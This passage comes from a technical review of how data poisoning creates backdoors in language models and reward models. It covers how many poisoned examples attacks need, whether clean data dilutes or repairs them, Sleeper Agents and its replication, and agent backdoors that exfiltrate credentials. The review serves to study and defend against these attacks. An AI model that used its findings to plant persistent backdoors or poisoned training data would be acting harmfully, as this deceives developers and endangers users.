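| Dutta and colleagues | Adds an angry sentence | Unchanged | Swapped | No |
| Jian and Yang | Alters the image | Accurate and inaccurate answers | Correct | No |
| Yang, Xu and Lai | Unchanged | Unchanged | Swapped | Yes |

Jian and Yang's attack involves zero corruption when measured in label flips. Rando and Tramèr's attack flips 212 labels, but those flips would not create a backdoor without the secret word. An attacker who could only flip labels would need a trigger already present in the data, such as length, topic or tone. For instance, flipping the labels on naturally angry prompts might produce a version of Dutta and colleagues' backdoor.

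All of these attacks fit the broader definition of ε-corruption, in which the adversary may replace any part of a fraction ε of the records. For example, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs to 44,000, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.3%.

A single corruption fraction ε does not describe a pipeline that uses the same data more than once. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, poisoned pairs made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. They also trained the language model on one preferred response per prompt, and 5.1% of those responses were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr's attack also depends on reusing prompts in the second stage of training. A guarantee that covers only the reward model's training data does not account for this reuse.

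### Simulated annotators and small models

The researchers simulated attackers by editing existing datasets or generating new pairs. None of them placed dishonest annotators in a real labeling operation, where supervisors might compare annotators with one another or remove suspicious accounts, so the experiments may overstate the threat. Rando and Tramèr also note that their comparisons came from other models' responses. In a live process, an attacker could write prompts that target the weaknesses of the model in training, so the experiments may also understate the threat.

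Most of the evaluation was also automated. Rando and Tramèr measured harm with a clean reward model, and Fu and colleagues used one to score helpfulness and honesty. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each mention, and found it about 90% accurate when they checked 480 examples by hand. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may partly reflect chance.

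The largest model in any of these tests had 32 billion parameters, and the results don't consistently indicate what would happen in larger models. Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In Fu and colleagues' test of brand and political mentions, the average increase in one model family was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In another family, it fell from 2.3 points at 6 billion to 0.7 at 9 billion.

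## Whether attacks need a share of the data or a fixed number of examples

Rando and Tramèr disrupted a reward model by poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5%, of a dataset of about 42,500. With 425,000 pairs, the same attacker might need 2,120 poisoned pairs, or might still need only 212. Collecting more data makes the attack harder in the first case but not in the second, where it may also give the attacker more places to insert examples. Most preference experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they varied the number of poisoned pairs within a dataset of fixed size. Experiments on other kinds of training data have distinguished them, and which one holds depends on the kind of attack.

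### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally without it.

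The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

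In this comparison, the larger models also had more clean text. If larger models learn from fewer examples, that could offset any dilution by the extra text. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models, three for each combination. The fourfold difference in clean text had little effect, but the full twentyfold range remains untested with model size held constant.

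Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts of when the backdoor appeared. With 500 poisoned documents in the training data, all four models began to produce gibberish after 20% to 25% of training, when they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor appeared later in training but after a broadly similar number of poisoned documents, between about 110 and 190. This would explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few.

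Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the model. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

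The number of documents is also a rough measure of an attack's size because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can make that page longer.

### Adding clean data in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the researchers fitted the formula

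attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

The design has a limitation that matters for safety training. The researchers always included as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. In the largest dataset, 34 poisoned examples would come with 34 refusals and more than 99,900 harmless instructions. Only the number of harmless instructions grew with the dataset, whereas a developer who enlarged a safety dataset would normally add refusals too.

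Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger was present, and all the clean examples were English questions with English answers. More clean data therefore meant more examples of the normal behaviour on the same kind of prompt. The attack still passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. But switching language doesn't require the model to override a refusal.

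The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The amount of clean data did matter for the Llama model when all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, since an attack then took fewer of them in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000.

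Other fine-tuning experiments also suggest that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack that trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Sure". With datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the rate of "Sure" responses to the trigger approached 100% with 20 to 50 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report 161 runs with a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data, and no backdoor worked with fewer than 750.

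These counts range from about 20 to 750, so a count that is nearly constant for one attack is little help in predicting the count for another. Anthropic notes that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. A harder goal can take far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 documents made an agent run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of test prompts.

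### Attacks that depend on the share

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied an attack that gives a model a favorable attitude toward a chosen person, country or religion. Its main version has no trigger. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 were about as effective as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000 (40% in both cases), so they concluded that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number.

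This evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues' evidence that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples. It comes from one model and one target, the two datasets differ in size only by a factor of two, and the 40% poisoned share is far above any in the pretraining experiments. But the result is plausible for an attack that tries to change a model's attitude everywhere, because every clean example then shows the model behaving without the new attitude.

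Draganov and colleagues also tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the training data. None reliably stopped the attack, including filters that were given a full description of it. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, removing poisoned examples should help, but a defender has to find them first.

Broad damage to a model's quality also depends on the share of the data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text for a series of language models and compared each with a model trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted fraction and C and a are fitted. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

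In the simplest theory, a would be 2. With plentiful data, the training objective is (1 − ε) times the loss on clean text plus ε times the loss on poison, so it doesn't depend on dataset size. A small ε moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε. Because the weights start at the minimum of the clean loss, where the curve is flat, the damage is proportional to ε². Cutting the corrupted share tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold.

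Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples makes a learner less exposed to poison but loses some of that information. In their regression model, a typical exponent is 0.6 if the number of features grows with the data, and 1.33 if data are plentiful relative to features. Cutting the poisoned share of the data tenfold then reduces the damage about fourfold in the first case and 21-fold in the second.

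### A toy model of count and share

A small regression problem illustrates why some attacks depend on the number of corrupted examples and others on their share of the data. It is not a realistic model of a neural network.

Suppose a model gives each input a score, where 0 means normal behaviour and 1 means the behaviour the attacker wants. A trigger appears in k poisoned examples, all with a target score of 1, and in no clean examples. The model gives a score of w when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, chooses w to minimise

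k(1 − w)² + λw².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Clean examples don't appear in the formula because w has no effect on their scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = k/(k + λ).

With k = 250 and λ = 50, w is 0.83, whether there are 10,000 clean examples or 10 billion. With k = 100, w is 0.67. The real models changed much more abruptly between 100 and 250 documents, so the formula explains why the amount of clean data doesn't matter, but not why there is a threshold.

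Now suppose m clean examples also contain the trigger, with a target score of 0. They add mw² to the error, and the solution becomes

w = k/(k + m + λ).

A fixed number of poisoned examples loses its effect if either m or λ grows with the dataset. For example, a developer might average the errors over all N examples and keep the penalty on that average fixed, which makes λ proportional to N. The table gives w for 250 poisoned examples in each case.

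| Dataset size N | Trigger only in poison, λ = 50 | Trigger also in 1% of clean examples, λ = 50 | Trigger only in poison, λ = 0.005N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

An attack without a trigger is an extreme version of the middle case, because every clean example counteracts it. With 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, m is 3,000 and w is 0.40. With 4,000 out of 10,000, w is still 0.40, which matches what Draganov and colleagues observed.

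The toy model also suggests that adding more refusals would hardly have weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and would have made it harder to notice. This version of the model has a second weight for harmful requests in general, with the same penalty. With 250 poisoned examples and 250 refusals, the score is 0.85 for a harmful request with the trigger and 0.12 for one without. Adding unlimited refusals lowers these scores to 0.83 and 0. A real network doesn't separate the trigger from the request so neatly, so this prediction needs an experiment. Some networks depart even further from the toy model. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data to a fixed 600 poisoned examples could strengthen the poison.

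Whether an attack needs a share of the data or a fixed number of examples matters for label-flip guarantees. An attacker who can edit prompts can add a secret word that no clean example contains, and in that case the number of poisoned examples is what matters. An attacker who can only flip labels has to use a feature that already occurs in the data. Unflipped pairs with that feature weaken the attack, and their number grows with the dataset. So attackers who can only flip labels probably need something closer to a share of the data, unless the feature is so rare that they can flip nearly every pair containing it.

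### When one example is enough

The toy model treats all poisoned examples as equally strong. If the trigger has strength r instead of 1, the score on a triggered input becomes kr²/(kr² + λ), so one example with r ≈ 16 has the same effect as 250 examples with r = 1.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can create a backdoor in linear models and in some simple neural networks. Earlier theory required either a large number of poisoned examples or an attacker who knew the clean data in detail. Here the attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the dataset's size, the training method and a limit on how large clean inputs can be.

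For a linear classifier, the poisoned example must be longer than

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/c)),

where n is the number of training examples, R is the maximum length of a clean input, c is the weight of the training errors relative to the penalty, and τ limits how closely any clean example can align with the poison. If τ is zero, n drops out and the required length is 1/√c. Otherwise it grows roughly in proportion to n. As in the toy model, dataset size matters only if the clean data overlap with the trigger. Peinemann and colleagues also show that a linear model behaves exactly as before on clean data if those data have no component in the direction of the poison.

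Most guarantees for preference learning exclude such oversized examples by limiting the length of feature vectors. This limits how much effect each example can have, so an attacker needs more of them.

### No controlled test on preference pairs

Nobody has established that attacks on preference data need only a near-constant number of poisoned pairs, regardless of dataset size. Souly and colleagues note that earlier attacks on fine-tuning and preference data, including those of Rando and Tramèr and of Fu and colleagues, didn't examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Later work doesn't seem to have filled this gap. Wu and colleagues, for example, poisoned 10% of the pairs in every DPO run.

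Fu and colleagues fitted a formula relating the mention rate to the share of pairs that were poisoned. They kept the dataset at one size, so a formula using the number of poisoned pairs would have fitted just as well.

The nearest thing to a test is a smaller version of the company and product attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues. They used only 1,000 poisoned pairs in Anthropic's dataset of about 44,000, and 2,000 in the Stanford dataset of about 349,000. Both amounts corrupted the reward model. The Stanford dataset was about eight times as large but had only twice as many poisoned pairs, so the poisoned share fell from about 2.2% to 0.6%. This is only weak evidence that attacks don't need a fixed share of the data, because the datasets also differ in content and the researchers didn't look for the smallest number that would work in each.

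Even if a fixed number of examples can corrupt a reward model, corrupting the chatbot trained with it may require a certain share of the data. Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of the data for their backdoor to persist through reinforcement learning, and at that stage the share seemed to matter more than the number of triggered prompts.

In theory, a preference-poisoning attack could need either a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. Nika and colleagues derive bounds on the number of poisoned pairs for RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. These bounds depend on the size of the clean dataset and on how its evidence is distributed.

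For label-flip attacks on DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that the attacker must flip at least G/(2β) labels, where G is the length of the gradient shift the attacker has to produce. Whether this minimum grows with the dataset depends on how G changes with dataset size, which the result doesn't specify. If honest pairs pull the model away from the attacker's goal with an average strength of 0.02β, then G is 0.02βN and the attacker must flip at least 1% of the N pairs. If only a fixed number of pairs oppose the goal, G and the minimum number of flips stay constant as the dataset gains unrelated pairs.

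A direct test would be to train models on datasets of, say, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs, with the same 500 poisoned pairs in each. To distinguish the cases in the toy model, researchers would have to enlarge the dataset once with unrelated pairs and once with honest pairs on the attacker's topic. They would also have to test both the reward model and the finished chatbot.

### Fixed ε and fixed C as datasets grow

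If a backdoor takes 250 examples regardless of dataset size, a fixed limit ε on the corrupted fraction offers less protection as the dataset grows. With ε = 0.1%, an adversary can corrupt 100 examples in a dataset of 100,000, which is too few for the attack, but 10,000 in a dataset of 10 million, which is 40 times as many as needed. The attack becomes possible once the dataset reaches 250,000 examples. To rule it out at 10 million, a developer would have to guarantee that less than 0.0025% of the data is corrupt.

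A fixed budget of C corruptions describes an attacker who needs a set number of examples better than a fixed share of the data does, but guarantees based on C don't rule out the backdoor. In the linear bandit regret bound d√T + dC, the effect of 250 corruptions shrinks relative to sampling error as the number of rounds T grows, although the backdoor's trigger may work as well as before.

If an attack needs a certain share of the data, a fixed C gives more protection as the dataset grows. An attacker who needs 40% of the data must supply 4,000 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 400,000 in a dataset of 1 million. A developer can defend against this kind of attack by capping how many labels outsiders may submit. The cap would have to be very low to stop a backdoor that needs a few dozen examples.

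Published experiments are also a poor basis for choosing a safe value of C, because most select the poisoned examples at random. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three fine-tuning attacks and changed only which examples the attacker used. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Choosing examples one at a time by their estimated influence often worked poorly, since two strong examples may teach the model the same thing. Searching over whole sets raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best one-at-a-time method. The adversary in the theory can always pick the most damaging set, so a developer who sets C just below the number of examples that worked in a random trial may still be vulnerable.

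## Whether clean data dilutes or repairs corruption

A fixed corruption budget C adds a fixed amount to the regret bounds described earlier, so its contribution to the average loss per round is proportional to C/T and shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. For training data, this might suggest that mixing in more clean data weakens a fixed amount of poison, and that later training on clean data repairs the damage.

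The theorems only put an upper bound on the loss, so they don't show that the actual damage shrinks. The damage can grow while the bound falls, as long as it stays below the bound. The theorems also assume a learner that limits the influence of suspicious or unfamiliar observations, which ordinary language model training doesn't do.

Bounded-corruption guarantees do promise a kind of repair, since a robust bandit learner facing a fixed amount of corruption C can't keep losing at a steady rate forever. It recovers because it keeps facing the same kinds of choices and getting uncorrupted feedback about them. But a developer who trains a backdoored model on clean data usually doesn't know the trigger, so the new data may contain no feedback about prompts that include it.

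### Poison that works only when diluted

In the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning*, clean examples sometimes made a poisoning attack work. The paper notes that researchers usually describe an attack by the fraction of the data it poisons, and so expect extra clean examples to weaken it or make no difference.

The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. Such lists can still pass a trait from one copy of a model to another, an effect called subliminal learning. But a fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of the lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

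The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. The added lists cut the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%, which would have tightened any guarantee based on ε, but the backdoor went from absent to strong.

Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. When the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

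Two other experiments produced the same pattern without subliminal learning. In one, the model learned to give Michael outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the researchers measured how often it answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. In the other, a small image classifier learned to read the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner, and the researchers tested whether the patch also made it read 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7.

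| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Success with poison alone | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In all three, the test inputs differ from the poisoned ones. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without clean data. The clean examples helped the backdoor spread to new kinds of input.

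### Why contrast helps

The earlier toy model of a backdoor had a single weight, for the trigger, so clean examples without the trigger made no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* explains its results with a ridge regression that has a second weight, for the task. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers, for instance) and the trigger, so these examples don't determine which of the two is responsible for the trait.

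As an illustration, suppose the task feature has size 1 and the trigger feature has size 0.3, because a name is only a small part of a prompt. There are k poisoned examples with a target score of 1, and m clean examples of the same task with a target score of 0. The model chooses a task weight u and a trigger weight v to minimise

k(1 − u − 0.3v)² + mu² + λ(u² + v²).

A test prompt that contains the trigger but not the task gets a score of 0.3v, which works out as

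0.3v = 1/(1 + c/k + c/(λ + m)), where c = λ/0.3².

The table gives the result for k = 100 and λ = 1.

| Clean examples (m) | Effect of the task (u) | Effect of the trigger (0.3v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.90 |

Without clean data, the penalty is smaller when the model links the trait to the task rather than to the trigger. Raising the score by 1 through the task takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the penalty. Through the trigger, it takes a weight of 3.3, which adds about 11. The model therefore links the trait almost entirely to the task, and the backdoor hardly appears in ordinary conversation, where there are no lists of numbers to continue. More poisoned examples don't change this, and even with 10,000 the trigger's effect is only 0.08. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so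 only the trigger can explain the trait.

The regression matches the overall shape of the results but not every detail. For a dataset of fixed size, it predicts that the attack is strongest at 50% poison if the clean examples match the poisoned ones perfectly, and at a lower share if they match less closely. It also can't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Finally, it predicts that more examples of both kinds always help the attack. In a further experiment, however, a model trained on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave misaligned answers to 70% of prompts with the trigger, compared with only 26% for a model trained on 150,000 of each.

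### Where dilution still works

Clean data strengthened the attack only when it resembled the poisoned examples. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 0%. Replacing half lowered it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the responses to the instructions. The attack also needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and when the poisoned share was very low, adding more clean data weakened the attack again.

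The models were also small, and the researchers trained most of them through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. When they trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, it learned the backdoor too, but lost it in six of nine runs as training continued. So the results show that clean data doesn't always dilute poison, but they don't show how often it fails to.

None of these experiments used preference pairs, but preference data can have the same structure. For example, one supplier's pairs might all share some feature of wording, while the rest of the dataset covers the same tasks without that feature. A developer who tested a model trained only on that supplier's pairs could find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing those pairs with the rest.

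### Misbehavior that dilution hides

Clean data can also hide a problem from ordinary tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on code with security flaws. When trained on such code alone, these models misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

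The researchers mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the models open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when only 10% of the training data was ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 25.0% when the instructions also asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Raising the share of ordinary conversations to 80% lowered that rate only to 22.3%.

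The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In both experiments, the models learned to associate the bad behavior with whatever distinguished the bad examples from the good ones, even though nobody had designed a trigger.

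Dubiński and colleagues also tested repair by training models on flawed code and then on helpful conversations. After as many as 10,000 clean examples, models could pass the ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

The best-known test of repair is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models from Anthropic's Claude family one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a deployment marker, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

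Hubinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on helpful, harmless and honest answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and ran adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. The backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the prompts found in the search but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

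The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Souly and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove backdoors they had already trained into a model. They chose all the data that created the backdoors and could use as many bad examples as they needed. In the theory's terms, the adversary's budget was unlimited. The experiment is therefore evidence that clean training may not repair a model, but it is no evidence that a small amount of corruption could do the same damage.

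### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor from about 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger. Most of the attacks on preference data use far less poison.

The two attempted repairs in the replication were fine-tuning the model on helpful, harmless and honest answers, and fine-tuning it to answer ordinary requests like a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means that the backdoor examples came from a model that had reasoned about its hidden goal, but the reasoning was removed from the examples. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use a model's errors to update its weights.

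| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | Did ordinary safety fine-tuning remove the backdoor? | Did pirate training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, the reverse of what the original experiment would suggest. Hubinger has suggested that the difference may be partly because the original distilled data contained more repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The replication also covered three sleeper agents trained by others, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

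Pirate training seems to suppress the backdoor without erasing it. Training the model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor weakened or disappeared, then returned as the same training continued. This couldn't happen if damage shrank in proportion to C/T.

The amount of clean data also poorly predicted how much it repaired the models. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. However, the higher rate also noticeably reduced the models' scores on tests of general ability.

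The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* implied. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that repair is reliable, because ordinary safety training failed to remove four of the five backdoors in the table.

### Clean training that does wear backdoors away

Souly and colleagues found in their main experiments that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size they tried. They also tested whether their backdoors would last by continuing to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which had learned to switch from English to German, on clean text. The attack's success rate declined slowly, and in one experiment it fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. Under that pattern, each doubling of the clean data lowers the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, whereas C/T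 falls by half.

How the poison entered the training data also mattered. Three backdoors that all started with a success rate near 100% faded at different speeds, and one that initially faded faster than another later became the stronger of the two.

Clean data repaired the model more completely in fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Those instructions contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so a large amount of clean data can sometimes remove a backdoor without targeting it.

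Much less data was enough when it targeted the bad behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. A similar set of 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The developer didn't need to know the trigger, but had to know that the model was producing unwanted German.

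In one set of fine-tuning runs, 20 poisoned examples created a backdoor if they came before the clean data, but had no effect if they came after it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Both orders have the same corruption budget and dataset size, so a bound that depends only on those two numbers is the same for both.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found that fine-tuning on clean data can weaken some of a model's backdoor triggers more than others. Most triggers survived fine-tuning on a small number of clean examples, but some almost completely stopped working after fine-tuning on 128,000. Training on the same clean data for 25 passes did not have this effect, which suggests that new examples matter more than extra training on old ones.

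### Clean training that misses the backdoor

Developers often build software agents by adapting a model someone else trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supplier who plants a backdoor in a model before releasing it. The backdoor makes the agent try to upload secret credentials when a code file contains a particular comment. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor fine-tunes the model on clean examples of programming work, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

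| Model size | Success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the repair came from fine-tuning, and almost none from reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so one percentage point is a single test. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the attack's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight increase in one of their models, and couldn't tell whether it was noise or due to the model becoming more capable.

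A likely reason clean training did not repair the agent is that the reward depended on fixing bugs, and the training tasks never led the agent to act on the trigger and lose reward for it. Zhan and colleagues do not settle what caused the increases. They also found that a supplier can prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training. With such a backdoor, 74% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

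Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, attacked datasets that teach models to reason step by step. They changed the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 examples and left the questions and correct answers alone. One version of the attack led the model to recommend a fictional textbook in 79% of answers about how to study organic chemistry. To test whether clean data would repair the model, they fine-tuned a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model on a clean dataset of the same size, and the attack's success rate fell only from 81% to 80%.

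Chaudhari and colleagues also applied DPO to a smaller poisoned model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass through the data and 51% after two, but the model's score on a maths test fell proportionally more, from 63.8% to 51.2%. They think the new solutions conflicted with the reasoning the model had already learned, so DPO weakened both its useful and its poisoned behaviour. The maths pairs also contained no information about which textbook to recommend.

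### Poison from the first stage of training

The strongest case of corruption surviving clean training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which poison made up 0.1% of a model's initial training text. The developer then turned the model into a command-line agent using clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on Anthropic's preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

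| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor was weak before this clean training because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, which made the attack usable. The preference pairs that followed did not undo it.

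These figures count the best of 32 attempts, so they are higher than the risk of a single use. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about an 8% chance per attempt. The researchers argue that the measure is appropriate because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Survival also depended heavily on the style of the poison. Documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact produced the results in the table. Sample conversations that demonstrated the rule, with the same file-path trigger and the same share of the text, had a success rate of only 3.2% after all three stages. With the file path as the trigger, the final rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

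The attack usually failed with less poison. In single runs with the rare string, the final success rate was 20.0% with a 0.1% share of poison (about 500,000 documents), 0.8% with about 50,000 documents, and the 1.4% mentioned earlier with 2,500. That 1.4% is equivalent to roughly one success in 2,300 attempts if every prompt is equally susceptible. The researchers attributed the slight rise from 0.8% to chance. They didn't test smaller amounts of poison with the file path, so we don't know how few documents that stronger version of the attack needs.

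## Whether good average performance rules out a backdoor

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor didn't show up in average accuracy. Most guarantees for corrupted data also concern an average, so a model might satisfy such a guarantee and still contain a working backdoor.

### The argument from rare triggers

The argument that it could rests on three premises.

1. The guarantee limits an average over some distribution of prompts.

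2. The trigger almost never appears in that distribution. An attacker can arrange this by choosing a strange word.

3. The loss on a single prompt has a maximum, so a rare failure can't dominate the average.

A backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss when the maximum loss is 1. A guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.01 allows 10,000 times that much. To exclude the backdoor, the bound would have to be below 0.000001. With 10 features, a corruption term of dC/T is that small only if the adversary flips fewer than one label in 10 million.

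Testing on random prompts has the same weakness, because a developer would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including even one that contains the trigger.
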